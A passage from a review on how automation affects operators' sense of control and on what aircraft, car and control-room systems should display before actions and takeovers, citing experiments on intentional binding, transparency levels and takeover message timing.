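| Berberian and colleagues | Chose, set and engaged a heading, one step more at each level | Fewer steps each time, then none | Fell at each level (ratings and estimates) |
| Zanatto and colleagues | Prompted the key press, then replaced it | Pressed the key, then nothing | Fell at each level (estimates) |
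| Wen and colleagues | Ignored wrong commands | All the steering | Rose when the task was hard (ratings) |
| Ueda and colleagues | Removed part of the error | All the steering | Rose at 33%, fell below manual at 95% (ratings) |

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. People felt more in control where they kept steering throughout and the computer improved the result. They felt less in control where the computer took decisions or actions away from them, possibly without improving the result.

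Automation can increase the feeling of control by improving performance only if there is room for improvement. Help made no difference to the students who steered a responsive dot, because they were already doing well. Choosing a heading to avoid one other aircraft was probably easy too, so automation could do little to improve performance in that experiment but could reduce the participants' role in the task.

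This may also explain the result of a driving-simulator study described in Wen and colleagues' review. The simulator corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road, which seems similar to ignoring wrong commands, but drivers still felt less in control than when they drove manually. Wen and colleagues think the drivers could easily detect the intervention. Feeling the car turn against one's own steering is perhaps more disturbing than being told in general that help exists. The drivers also presumably knew how to stay on a road, so the system could do little to help them.

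Continued input matters because it gives people something to compare with the result. Ueda and colleagues use this comparison to explain their turning point. At 33% automation, participants couldn't see how much of the movement was their own, so they judged their control by how well the task was going. At 95%, the cursor moved so differently from their hands that good performance no longer convinced them they were in control. Ueda and colleagues therefore expect the turning point to come at a higher level of automation on a tanker, which responds so slowly that the person steering can hardly predict where it should be.

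Who decides seems to have a separate effect on the feeling of control. In an experiment on joint action that Wen and colleagues review, one person decided what to do and the other followed. When the two had the same intention, both felt strongly in control. When their intentions conflicted, only the decider still felt in control. An operator who agrees with the machine's choice may therefore lose little feeling of control by leaving the choice to the machine, but may lose more when they would have chosen differently.

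None of these experiments varied performance, input and decisions independently, so we cannot tell from them how much each contributes. Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, notes that users of assistive robots sometimes prefer to operate the robot directly because it gives them more control, even though they perform worse that way.

The experiments also kept the level of automation constant for a whole trial or block, whereas a handover changes it within seconds. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) is a simulator study of how passing control between a driver and a car with conditional automation affects the driver's sense of agency. With 33 participants, it also covers perceived danger, trust, and whether drivers agreed with the car's decisions to hand over control. Measuring agreement makes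 sense because followers feel differently when they would have chosen otherwise.

### Does binding measure control or causation?

One experiment fits this explanation badly. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) analyzed data from 34 people who had to avoid a cloud of moving dots by pressing a left or right arrow key. Participants chose the direction themselves on half of the trials and pressed the key the computer had selected on the other half. Depending on the block, the computer's choices were less accurate than the participants' own, about as accurate, or more accurate. On half of the trials, the computer also displayed its confidence in each answer. Participants estimated the delay between each key press and the sound that followed it.

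Binding was strongest with the least reliable computer. People underestimated the delay by an average of 159 ms with that computer and 127 ms with the most reliable one. Reliability had this effect only when the computer displayed its confidence (184 ms against 121 ms). Binding was slightly stronger when the computer chose (151 ms) than when the participant did (137 ms), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. In the aircraft experiment, letting the computer choose the heading had weakened binding.

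Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted stronger binding with the unreliable system. They argue that people put more mental effort into a task when they can't rely on the help they are getting, and that binding reflects this effort. They didn't ask participants to rate their control, in case doing so influenced later judgments of the system, so we don't know whether participants felt more in control with the unreliable system. Participants did find it less useful, rating it 45 out of 100, against 67 for the most reliable one. If binding measures felt control, this is evidence against the idea that operators accept systems that make them feel in control, but if it measures effort, the result has little bearing on that idea.

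The doubt about what binding measures goes well beyond this experiment. Many psychologists now think binding reflects perceived causation. On this view, people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, and a voluntary action is merely a very clear cause.

The strongest evidence for the causal view comes from virtual reality. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) compared events with and without an intention, keeping everything else as similar as possible. A NeuroBanter blog post by one of the researchers, *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), describes the setup. Volunteers wore a headset that showed a virtual hand. In one condition they pressed a virtual button and felt a touch on their real finger. In another the button moved down on its own. The perceived interval shrank by the same amount whether or not people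 acted, as long as what they perceived matched in time and space.

*On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, a critical review, adds that studies that find an effect of intention tend to find a small one. It also uses the twitch experiment as evidence against the experiment's original interpretation. If intention caused binding, an involuntary twitch should produce none, and the interval should seem roughly normal, as it did with the click. Instead, the interval seemed longer. According to the review, this would be expected if the brain were working out which events belong together.

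The best evidence on the other side also comes from involuntary movement. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* used electrical stimulation to move people's muscles and had them judge when the movement happened. The shift in the perceived time of the action differed clearly between voluntary and involuntary movements, which the researchers attribute to intention rather than to the causal link between movement and tone. If they are right, the experiments on automation used the wrong version of the method, because an estimate of the whole interval can't isolate the shift in the action's perceived time.

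The aircraft experiment also gives the agency view some support. At the three lower levels of automation, the same button press caused the same maneuver, so a purely causal account should predict the same binding at each. But that account could still explain the result if people saw their button press as a smaller part of the cause once the computer had picked the heading.

Even basic intentional binding is not easy to reproduce in new settings. In Mariano (2026), *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, 70 adults switched on a virtual light bulb with hand movements that were either their own or passive. In one of the two experiments, the perceived interval between movement and light shrank more for passive movements at delays of 400 and 600 ms, the opposite of what intentional binding predicts.

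Binding and ratings of control can also move in opposite directions. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, although people who perform better usually say they feel more in control. Better performance seems to explain why the students with the assisted dot felt more in control, so an experiment that measured only binding might have missed the effect or found the opposite.

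The preregistered study *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action in human-human dyads but not in human-computer dyads* found that binding tracked felt control when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. On present evidence, a shorter perceived interval is therefore poor evidence that an operator feels in control of an automated system. Stronger support for the claim that automation weakens felt control comes from people's own reports, including those of the 13 people who rated their part in each maneuver and the 60 who kept a cursor on a moving bar.

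## What to tell the operator about the system's next action

An autopilot about to turn away from another aircraft can show the pilot the turn itself, its goal, the reason for it, the system's confidence in it, or the maneuvers the system rejected. Experiments on showing such information have had mixed results. Most of the results fit the idea that a message helps mainly when it tells operators something they can't already see or feel.

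### Five messages for one conflict

Suppose an aircraft is flying due east, on a heading of 90 degrees. Another aircraft at the same altitude is crossing its path from right to left, and the autopilot is about to turn right to pass behind it.

| Content | Possible message | What the pilot can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | "Right turn, heading 120" | Check that the aircraft flies this turn |
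| Goal | "Pass behind traffic, then rejoin route" | Judge whether the turn serves its purpose, and expect the turn back |
| Reason | "Traffic ahead, same altitude, crossing right to left" | Check that the conflict is real |
| Confidence | "Right turn: 85%" | Decide how closely to examine the choice |
| Rejected options | "No climb: storm above. No left turn: crosses ahead of traffic" | Spot a mistake in the choice, or avoid a bad maneuver after taking over |

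The goal and the reason are easy to confuse because both answer "why?" The reason is the fact that prompted the action, and the goal is the state it should bring about. A pilot needs the goal to tell whether the aircraft will return to its route, but may not know where to look for the traffic without also knowing the reason.

In Pacherie's hierarchy, the goal is a distal intention and the next action is a proximal one. The other three kinds of content aren't intentions, so theories of felt control give less guidance about them.

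### The next action

*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people supervised an aircraft. Announcing what the system was about to do improved people's acceptance of the system and their performance. Pagliari and colleagues report that the messages in these experiments also made people feel more in control. The performance result matters most for takeovers. But the experiments don't establish that the next action is the best thing to announce, because a reason or a goal might have worked as well or better.

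The main evidence against this is the robot experiment that Berberian and colleagues describe, in which seeing the automation's commands did not make people feel more in control. Participants learned little from the commands because they already knew the robot was heading for the green target and could watch it move. Someone supervising an aircraft learns more from a display of the system's next action, because the aircraft can avoid traffic in several ways and the supervisor can't otherwise see which one the system has chosen until the maneuver begins.

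The robot result itself may also be unreliable. The researchers delayed the robot's response to people's commands by 400 or 1,000 milliseconds, and the length of the delay made no difference to felt control either. Many other experiments have found that longer delays weaken felt control, so this one may also have missed an effect of the display. Berberian and colleagues themselves called their experiment preliminary.

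### The goal behind the action

The most detailed evidence on showing goals comes from a cooking game. In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) had 60 people play a version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and make as many soups as they can in 50 seconds. The cooks fetch onions and tomatoes, put them in a pot, start it cooking and deliver the soup. Each participant controlled one cook, and a simple planning program controlled the other.

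These players worked alongside the machine instead of supervising it, but they too had to anticipate what it would do. If both cooks fetch the last onion for the same soup, one wastes a trip, and they can also block each other.

Half the players saw only the kitchen and the list of orders. The other half also saw their partner's intentions at all three of Pacherie's levels, from the recipe it was working on down to its movements. After three practice games, everyone played five blocks of ten games, then rated their agreement with 23 statements about the partner and the teamwork.

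Informed players trusted their partner more and gave it more credit for the team's work. They also rated the cooperation as slightly more fluent, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups' scores improved with practice and did not differ significantly, although Le Guillou and colleagues had expected informed players to score higher.

The size of the effect on trust follows from the test statistic, U, and the sizes of the two groups:

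U / (n₁ × n₂) = 574.5 / (30 × 30) ≈ 0.64

If you picked one informed and one uninformed player at random, the informed player would have the higher trust score about 64% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The p-value of 0.028 matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This result is therefore tentative on its own, but a second experiment found the same thing.

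Informed players also pressed fewer keys, but they performed useful actions, such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a dish, no less often. Le Guillou and colleagues therefore think that these players wasted less effort and adapted better to their partner. This is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and lower activity could be a bad sign in an operator who may have to take over.

The other results are somewhat worrying because informed players came to trust a program that wasn't especially good. Scores tended to be higher when the person did more and lower when the program contributed more. Informed players still gave the program more credit, and the messages raised its perceived contribution more than its actual one.

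### When trust costs points

*Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* (Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, 2023) shows this more clearly in a second experiment with 68 players. Players could now hand items to their partner. Informed players spent a larger share of their actions doing so and again reported more trust, but they scored significantly lower than the others. Berberian and colleagues think the program's poor play caused this, since every item a player handed over went to the weaker cook.

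Le Guillou's doctoral thesis, *Explicabilité de l'agent artificiel* (2023), reports an experiment in which showing the partner's intentions had less effect on ratings and behavior when the partner was more capable. Perhaps players cooperate with a competent partner even without seeing its intentions. If so, designers should be especially careful about displaying the intentions of mediocre systems, because the displays can raise trust the most in the systems that least deserve it.

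Another cooking-game experiment, with 100 players, measured felt control directly. In half of the games, only the human player could reach some ingredients, and so had to contribute. In those games, informed players felt more responsible for the result. Their feeling of control also followed events more closely. It was higher in more successful games and lower when the cooperation went badly. For an operator who may have to take over, this is more useful than feeling more in control, because a drop in the feeling can then serve as a warning.

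### Which level matters?

In these experiments, informed players saw several levels of intention together. The thesis also reports a study in which players saw only the partner's next actions or only its movements. These players showed no gain in trust, but they still behaved more cooperatively, and without the loss of points that came with seeing all the levels.

Knowing the partner's goal may be what builds trust. In a small kitchen, players can see their partner pick up an onion but not which recipe it is for. Testing a group that saw only the recipe would show whether knowing the goal is enough or whether people also need to see how the actions connect to it.

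*Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction*, a conference poster by Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023), reports a simulation of autonomous driving in which an implicit measure of felt control was highest when the car explained both its immediate and its longer-term intentions. This result also favors showing the two levels together, although the dispute over what intentional binding measures is a reason not to rely heavily on implicit measures.

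Announcing only the next action may still be reasonable, despite the lost trust. In the cooking game, that message made people more cooperative and did not lower their scores. It also lets a pilot check a turn as it happens. The goal is worth adding when the operator has to plan around the machine, for example when an air traffic controller is waiting to hear how far the aircraft will deviate from its route.

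### The reason for the action

In the driving simulator study *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo and colleagues (2014) played drivers a voice message just before the car braked automatically. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both.

Drivers who heard only about the system's action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason for it drove better, and drivers liked this message best. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

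This is consistent with the aircraft experiments, in which announcing the action helped, because drivers and aircraft supervisors lack different information. Drivers can feel a car brake, so a message about braking adds little, but they may not have noticed the obstacle. If supervisors of an aircraft can already see the conflicting traffic on their screen, they know why a maneuver is needed but not which one is coming.

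The result for the combined message also shows that a designer can't rely on what drivers prefer. Drivers liked the reason alone best, but they drove most safely with the combined message. Their negative feelings still matter for whether they accept the system.

The reasons in this experiment were facts about the road, which a driver can check by looking. A programmer might instead say that the system braked because two features of its input appeared together. Le Guillou and colleagues expect such causal explanations to be harder to extract from a machine-learning system than its intentions, especially if the system is built to choose a goal first and then the actions to reach it. An operator with only seconds to act could do little with such an explanation. Even if the system can't explain its internal workings, it may be able to show the object it detected.

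### How confident the system is

Operators can often see traffic or an obstacle for themselves, but they can't see how sure a system is of its choice. *The reliability of assistance systems*, discussed earlier for its odd results on binding, followed up an experiment that tested confidence displays more directly.

That first experiment, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), used a similar task of avoiding moving dots. Seeing the computer's confidence made people feel more in control and more confident in the decision, and they performed better. They also reported less effort and preferred the system that showed its confidence.

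In the follow-up by Vantrepotte and colleagues, people choosing the direction themselves were right 82% of the time with the confidence display and 79% without it. The gain was significant only with the most reliable computer.

It is unclear how much of this came from seeing the confidence values themselves, because a display reading "left 80, right 20" is also a recommendation to go left. On trials without the display, people who were free to choose got no recommendation, so they may have done worse only because they had less advice. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to give everyone the recommendation but show only some people the confidence values.

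The confidence display did help people judge the computer's choices. When the computer imposed a direction, people rated how much they agreed with it. With the display, their agreement rose steadily from the least to the most reliable computer, even on hard trials. Without the display, they could distinguish only the most reliable computer from the least reliable on those trials.

People were more satisfied with computers that showed their confidence (60 against 55 out of 100), but the difference was significant only for the least reliable computer. The display significantly improved people's choices only with the most reliable computer, so a satisfaction survey could easily mislead a designer about when the display improves choices.

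Vantrepotte and colleagues adjusted the confidence values to match each computer's accuracy. A system whose confidence matches its accuracy is called *calibrated*:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

If a system is calibrated, 85% of the choices it makes with 85% confidence are correct. If only 60% are correct, showing operators the 85% figure makes them more likely to let mistakes through. Designers should therefore measure calibration before displaying confidence. They should measure it under the conditions in which operators will have to intervene, because a system that is well calibrated in fine weather may be badly calibrated in a storm.

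Even a calibrated number needs interpretation. Let K be the cost of checking a proposal and L the loss if a wrong one goes ahead. If checking always catches the mistake, it is worthwhile when

(1 − c) × L > K, or equivalently c < 1 − K/L

If a wrong turn would be 1,000 times as bad as having to make a check, the pilot should check whenever the system's confidence is below 99.9%. Most people would probably find 95% reassuring, but the pilot should still check at that level. It may be better for the system to do this calculation and mark the proposals that need checking than to leave the pilot to interpret a percentage.

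The confidence figure also has to refer to something definite. In the dot task one direction was right and the other wrong, but an aircraft can often avoid traffic in several acceptable ways. A system's confidence that a right turn is the best maneuver might be only 55%, while its confidence that the turn is safe is close to 100%. A pilot deciding whether to intervene needs to know the confidence that the turn is safe, and showing only "55%" would cause needless alarm.

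### The options it rejected

There is less direct evidence about showing rejected options, but there is a good argument for it. Le Guillou and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argues that people mainly need an explanation when a system does something they didn't expect. A pilot who would have climbed to avoid traffic wants to know why the aircraft is turning instead. "No climb: storm above" answers that question, but "Traffic ahead" doesn't, because traffic is just as good a reason to climb.

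This message also lets the pilot correct the system. If the storm has moved away, the pilot knows which of the system's assumptions is out of date. People seem to lose the feeling of control mainly when they would have chosen differently from the system, so the message comes when that loss is most likely.

A full list of rejected maneuvers would take a long time to read, so the designer should usually show only the one that the operator would probably have chosen. Experienced pilots can tell the designer which maneuver that is for common conflicts. A system could also ask the pilot for a preference first and explain its choice only if it differs from the pilot's.

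Such a list can include only options that the system considered. A constraint display instead shows which actions are possible and leaves the choice to the pilot. The constraints may be physical, such as terrain and bad weather, or procedural, such as a minimum safe altitude (Friesen, 2022). In the example, the display could shade the headings that lead too close to the other aircraft and the altitudes inside the storm. The pilot could then judge any maneuver, including one that the system never considered.

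Constraints also stay useful for longer than advice. If the system fails, the turn it recommended is of little use, but the pilot still needs to know where the storm is. Researchers have observed that pilots of fixed-wing aircraft shift from preferring advice to preferring constraint displays when something unusual happens. The driving experiment shows that preferences can mislead, but this one makes sense for a pilot who has begun to doubt the advice. A constraint display still depends on working sensors, so the system should also show when it has lost the data behind the shading.

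### Choosing the content

The designer can first list what the operator already sees, hears and feels when the system acts, and leave out any message that only repeats it. The choice among the remaining messages depends on whether the operator is monitoring the system, deciding whether to veto its proposals, or taking over.

| Operator's task | Show first | Add | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
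| Monitoring | Next action | Goal, if the action would look odd or the operator must plan around it | Operators miss departures from the announced action, or keep wondering what the system is doing |
| Vetoing | Next action and reason | The likeliest alternative and why the system rejected it; confidence, if calibrated | Operators approve wrong proposals about as often as right ones |
| Taking over | What the system cannot handle, and why | The actions that are still possible | Operators take control quickly, then act wrongly |

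An operator who is *monitoring* compares what the machine does with what it should do. A designer can test whether a message about the next action helps with this by making a simulated aircraft announce a right turn and then fly left. If pilots don't notice, the message may be too vague (e.g. "avoiding traffic"), or they may not be reading it. In a second test, the aircraft makes the turn it announced, but the turn leads toward other traffic. Pilots who catch the first error but miss the second probably also need to be told the reason for the turn.

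*Vetoing* requires the operator to judge a proposal before the system acts on it, so the message has to contain something that could show the proposal to be wrong. Simply counting approvals says little about whether it does. Le Guillou and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's suggestions, and this happened whether or not the suggestions were correct. A better measure is

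discrimination = P(veto | wrong proposal) − P(veto | right proposal)

Suppose pilots veto 60% of wrong proposals and 20% of right ones. After the designer adds an explanation, they veto 45% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones. Pilots now accept more proposals and would probably say they trust the system more. But the gap between the two veto rates is still 40 percentage points, so pilots are no better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, and they now accept 55% of the wrong ones instead of 40%. If vetoing a right proposal does little harm and a wrong turn is dangerous, the explanation has made the system less safe. The designer could replace the explanation with the fact most likely to reveal an error, such as the position of the traffic.

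When an operator is *taking over*, the machine's next action matters much less, because the machine may not carry it out. In the example, a useful message would be "Autopilot cannot avoid traffic: turn control failed. Traffic crossing right to left. Climb blocked by storm." From this the pilot learns what has failed, where the danger is and that one tempting response, climbing, is ruled out. A confidence figure would add little, since the pilot has to act whether the system was 60% or 90% sure.

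An operator can take over quickly without having the right information, as Air France flight 447 showed. Designers should therefore look at the operator's first few actions after the takeover. The system should have shown the constraints if the operator tries a maneuver it had already ruled out, or the cause if the operator treats a symptom.

An operator may go from monitoring to taking over within seconds, and the display has to change just as fast. An announcement that stays on the screen after the system has given up control describes an action the system will no longer carry out. If "Right turn, heading 120" is still displayed after the autopilot disconnects, the pilot may believe that the aircraft is already turning.

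## How much information to show

A display can overload an operator even if every message is correct and up to date, as the rapidly changing fault messages on Air France flight 447 showed. Showing too little is also dangerous. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers intended an automatic function called MCAS to work without the pilots noticing. MCAS could push the nose down and contributed to two fatal crashes.

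Researchers use *transparency* to mean how much a system shows of its state, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. (In some other fields it means the opposite, a machine so unobtrusive that the user forgets it is there.) More transparency can help operators understand a system and catch its mistakes, but they need time to read what it shows, and while reading they aren't watching the road or the plant. A message that is easy to read during routine operation can be too long for a takeover.

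### Three levels of transparency

The best-known guide to what a system should show is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Barnes and colleagues developed for people working with military robots and planning software. It has three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating):

| Level | What the system shows | Example for an aircraft avoiding traffic |
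|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | "Turning right to heading 120 to pass behind traffic" |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account | "Traffic at same altitude. Storm above, so no climb" |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain that is | "Clear of traffic in 2 minutes, 95% likely" |

The levels describe kinds of information, but in experiments a higher level usually also means more information. Researchers typically show one group Level 1, another Levels 1 and 2, and a third all three. If the third group does best, the Level 3 prediction may have helped on its own, or only in combination with the other levels. The design also can't show whether people would have done just as well without the Level 2 reasoning.

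The main test of the model is probably *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent, which recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of the three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. A participant who always accepted the first choice would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

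People performed better as transparency increased. They took no longer to respond, and their workload was no higher by their own ratings or by objective measures. They also trusted the agent more, although Skraaning and colleagues point out that this held only in some blocks of the data.

This is a good result for the model, and including wrong recommendations makes it more convincing. But the participants were choosing between plans, not regaining control of a vehicle, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a person can read during a takeover. In another experiment with unmanned vehicles, more transparency did slow people's responses.

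*The Impact of Transparency on Driver Trust and Reliance* (2024) tested leaving out the middle level of information, the car's reasoning. In a driving simulator, 36 people rode in a car that drove itself around a stationary truck. One group saw only the car's action, another saw the action and the predicted outcome, and a third saw the reasoning as well. The second and third groups trusted the car about equally, and both trusted it more than the first group. Average workload scores were 84 with the action alone, 78 with the action and outcome, and 101 with all three. These differences weren't statistically significant, though one participant complained that the full display looked messy.

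The reasoning added nothing measurable here, perhaps because a truck blocking the lane needs no explanation. The car never asked anyone to take over, and only eight drivers did. Drivers who saw predictions looked at the road less, which is a concern only if the car might need them to take over.

### How often more transparency helps

Chen and colleagues wrote that people's performance consistently improved as their agents became more transparent. The results are more mixed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review of 17 experimental studies in safety-critical fields. About half of the studies were based on the SAT model.

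| Measure | Studies finding improvement | Studies finding no difference | Studies finding a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Speed of response to the system's proposals | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mental workload | 4 (lower) | The rest of those reporting it | 2 (higher) |

Transparency rarely did harm, but it often made no detectable difference. The first row counts a study as an improvement if awareness rose on at least one measure or in at least one of its experiments. The count also ignores the size of the effects. Some studies had as few as ten participants, and an experiment that small can easily miss a real benefit or harm.

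The benefits were clearest when people judged a system's proposals or supervised it and stepped in when necessary. The results were unclear for people who only monitored the system, partly because few of those studies measured performance. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other laypeople. Experts might need less explanation because they know the task, or they might make better use of the explanation they get.

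Skraaning and colleagues go further and argue that nobody has properly validated the SAT model. Designers have interpreted it inconsistently, sometimes putting the same information at different levels, so "Level 2" in one experiment may not match "Level 2" in another. A designer can still use the model as a checklist of things to consider, but it doesn't justify showing all three levels by default.

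### When more information didn't help

Some of the most useful evidence comes from nuclear control rooms. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators, which Van de Merwe and colleagues describe in some detail.

The first two experiments studied the automation of individual components, such as controllers. The more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected and included separate screens for closer monitoring. With these displays, operators reported less workload, responded faster to disturbances and detected more deviations in the process. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which spoken messages reported what equipment had failed and why.

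In the third experiment, a software agent started up the whole plant from cold. Extra displays showed the agent's current step, alerts, list of actions and completed actions. These displays didn't improve operators' awareness, workload or task success. Operators who had them also noticed fewer process deviations and checked the system's information less often.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators couldn't follow both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the way it reported its activity, so either change could have caused the result. Skraaning and Jamieson themselves warn against assuming that transparency helps with agents just because it helps with components. For now, it seems sensible to put information about the automation where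 the operator is already looking.

In the more recent *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues claim that showing aviators an extra panel of information increased their workload. They asked 24 US Army aviators to do four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing fuel. A computer either suggested automating a task or automated it without asking. In half of the sessions, the panel showed the computer's estimate of the aviator's workload and the thresholds at which it would act. Vogl and colleagues advise designers to show such information only on demand or in selected phases of a mission.

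Vogl and colleagues' figures are weak evidence for showing details on demand, though it may still be a good idea. Aviators rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with or without the panel. With it, they scored lower on understanding the situation (0.70 against 0.78, on a 0-to-1 scale) but much higher on predicting what would come next (0.63 against 0.29). Vogl and colleagues reversed some performance scores so that a higher number would mean more workload. With that reversal undone, aviators multitasked better with the panel (0.80 against 0.63). The panel also let aviators adjust how the computer made its decisions, so it added a control as well as information.

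*When more is less* (2025) reports a simulator study of conditional automation in which 48 drivers used an in-car assistant with low, medium or high transparency. Medium transparency was associated with lower workload, better situation awareness and more trust, but only when the assistant was reliable. Designers who test only a reliable system could therefore choose an amount of information that loses its advantage once the system starts making mistakes.

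### What a message costs during a takeover

Suppose a car must hand over to its driver because of roadworks, with a time budget of 7 seconds. The screen shows this message:

"Lane closed ahead. Take over now and move into the left lane."

It has 12 words. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, the driver reads four words a second:

reading time = 12 / (240 / 60) = 3 seconds

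share of the time budget = 3 / 7 ≈ 43%

That leaves 4 seconds to put down a phone, look at the road, find a gap in the left lane and steer. The message probably takes up more time than this, because the driver first has to notice it and find it on the screen. "Take over. Move left" has four words and takes 1 second to read, which is 14% of the available time. At the same reading speed, the 16-word message suggested earlier for a pilot whose autopilot can't avoid traffic takes 4 seconds.

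Adding information to a takeover request can slow drivers down. *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021) reviews 25 driving-simulator studies. It lists 17 results in which a change to the interface made drivers significantly faster, eight with no significant effect and three in which drivers were slower. (These add up to 28, though the review gives the total as 27.) In two of the three slower cases, researchers had added text or an icon to a sound-only takeover request. In one of them, the average takeover time rose from 4.32 to 4.88 seconds with an icon.

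Kim and colleagues point out that a slower response isn't always worse, because the driver may use the extra half second to understand the situation. In another study they reviewed, drivers got their hands on the wheel sooner when a spoken explanation was added to a beep. Designers therefore also have to look at how people drive after taking over to judge whether an addition was worthwhile.

The trade-off can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an item of information improves the operator's decision, *G* the value of that improvement, *t* the time needed to read the item and *c* the cost of each second of delay. The item is worth showing if

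p × G > t × c

Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but the rule explains why the right amount of information changes from moment to moment. While the car drives itself without trouble, *c* is close to zero, so even a long explanation may be worthwhile. During a takeover, *c* is high, so only short items that are likely to change what the driver does are worth the time.

### Spreading the facts over time

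It follows that a designer doesn't have to choose between a full explanation and a short request. The car can give the driver most of the facts before the takeover, when reading them costs little. Here is how it might divide the facts about the roadworks:

| Layer | What the driver sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous display | A bar showing how much of the automated stretch remains, and a symbol for how well the car detects the lane markings | Lets the driver check the car's state at a glance |
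| Advance notice | "Roadworks in 2 minutes: right lane closed, no lane markings. You will need to drive." | Explains the reason and allows the driver to prepare |
| Takeover request | "Take over. Move left." | Starts the handover and gives the first action |
| Right after the request | The free lane, highlighted on the windshield | Helps the driver carry out the maneuver |

The advance notice has 15 words and takes almost 4 seconds to read, longer than the message that used up 43% of the time budget. But with two minutes to go, it uses only about 3% of the available time. (How much notice to give is a separate question.)

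The studies in Kim and colleagues' review offer some support for each layer except the advance notice, which they didn't examine as a separate step. In three studies, the car continuously displayed how well its automation was performing, and takeover times fell in all three, significantly in two. Projecting information onto the driver's view of the road did not significantly change how soon drivers first intervened, but it improved their driving afterwards. Most of these studies tested one layer at a time, so a separate experiment is needed to test the stronger claim that drivers do better when the same facts arrive in stages than when they arrive all at once.

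Layering also has a weakness. Some failures, such as a camera suddenly stopping, give no advance notice, and a driver who was watching a film may have missed any earlier notice. The takeover request therefore has to make sense without the other layers. For a sudden failure, it may also need to name the cause, as in "Take over. Camera failed." On flight 447, two or three words would have been enough to report that the speed readings disagreed.

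### Finding the right amount for a task

The designer should start with the decision the operator has to make, then check whether each possible item of information could change it. The driver at the roadworks has to decide where to steer and whether to brake. The position of the free lane could change that decision, and so could a car coming up from behind in that lane, but the name of the road authority couldn't.

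One experiment in Kim and colleagues' review shows how much this choice matters. Each driver got one simple visual aid, which marked either the dangerous part of the road in red or the lane they should use in green. A quarter of the drivers with the red marking braked to a stop and stayed in their lane, while none of those with the green marking did.

After this first selection, the designer should test the display with real operators, removing one item at a time. Each comparison then shows what a single item contributes, which avoids the problem with stacked levels of transparency. After each removal, the designer should check for three kinds of problems.

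If operators miss more hazards or system errors when an item is removed, it should be restored. If they miss fewer, the item was a distraction, as the extra displays in the nuclear control room seem to have been. The test has to include situations in which the item matters. A sensor warning will look useless if the sensors never fail during the test, and reasons will look useless if the system is always right.

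If operators respond more slowly after the designer removes an item from the display, they may be searching for the missing fact elsewhere. The designer needs to find out what they are doing with the extra time. If they respond faster but then steer into the wrong lane, the shorter display has made them hasty.

Eye tracking can show whether people look at a message. In one study that Kim and colleagues describe, drivers playing a game while the car drove glanced up after about eight in ten messages about surrounding vehicles, but after only about two in ten about the car's own actions. An ignored message may still be useful but be in the wrong place or appear too often. If people still ignore it after it has been moved, the designer can probably remove it.

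Two items can also convey the same information. A driver may learn about the closed lane from either a map or a written notice, so removing one does no harm but removing both does. After each successful removal, the designer should therefore test the next item on the reduced display. If every item is tested on the full display, both the map and the notice may seem unnecessary and be deleted.

Small tests can easily make a removal look safer than it is. If operators miss none of *n* independent test events, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about

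3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 events without a miss, operators might still be missing one in ten. That may be acceptable for an item that only makes the ride more comfortable, but not for one that warns of a failed sensor. When a miss could be fatal, the designer needs far more trials before removing an item, or should keep it and make it shorter.

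## When to announce an action and how much notice to give before a handover

A system can announce an action it will perform itself, such as a turn, or request that the operator take over. These messages need different amounts of notice. If an autopilot announces a turn too late, the aircraft still turns, but the pilot can't anticipate or veto it. A car that requests a takeover too late may reach the limit of its abilities with nobody in control.

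### Before or after the action

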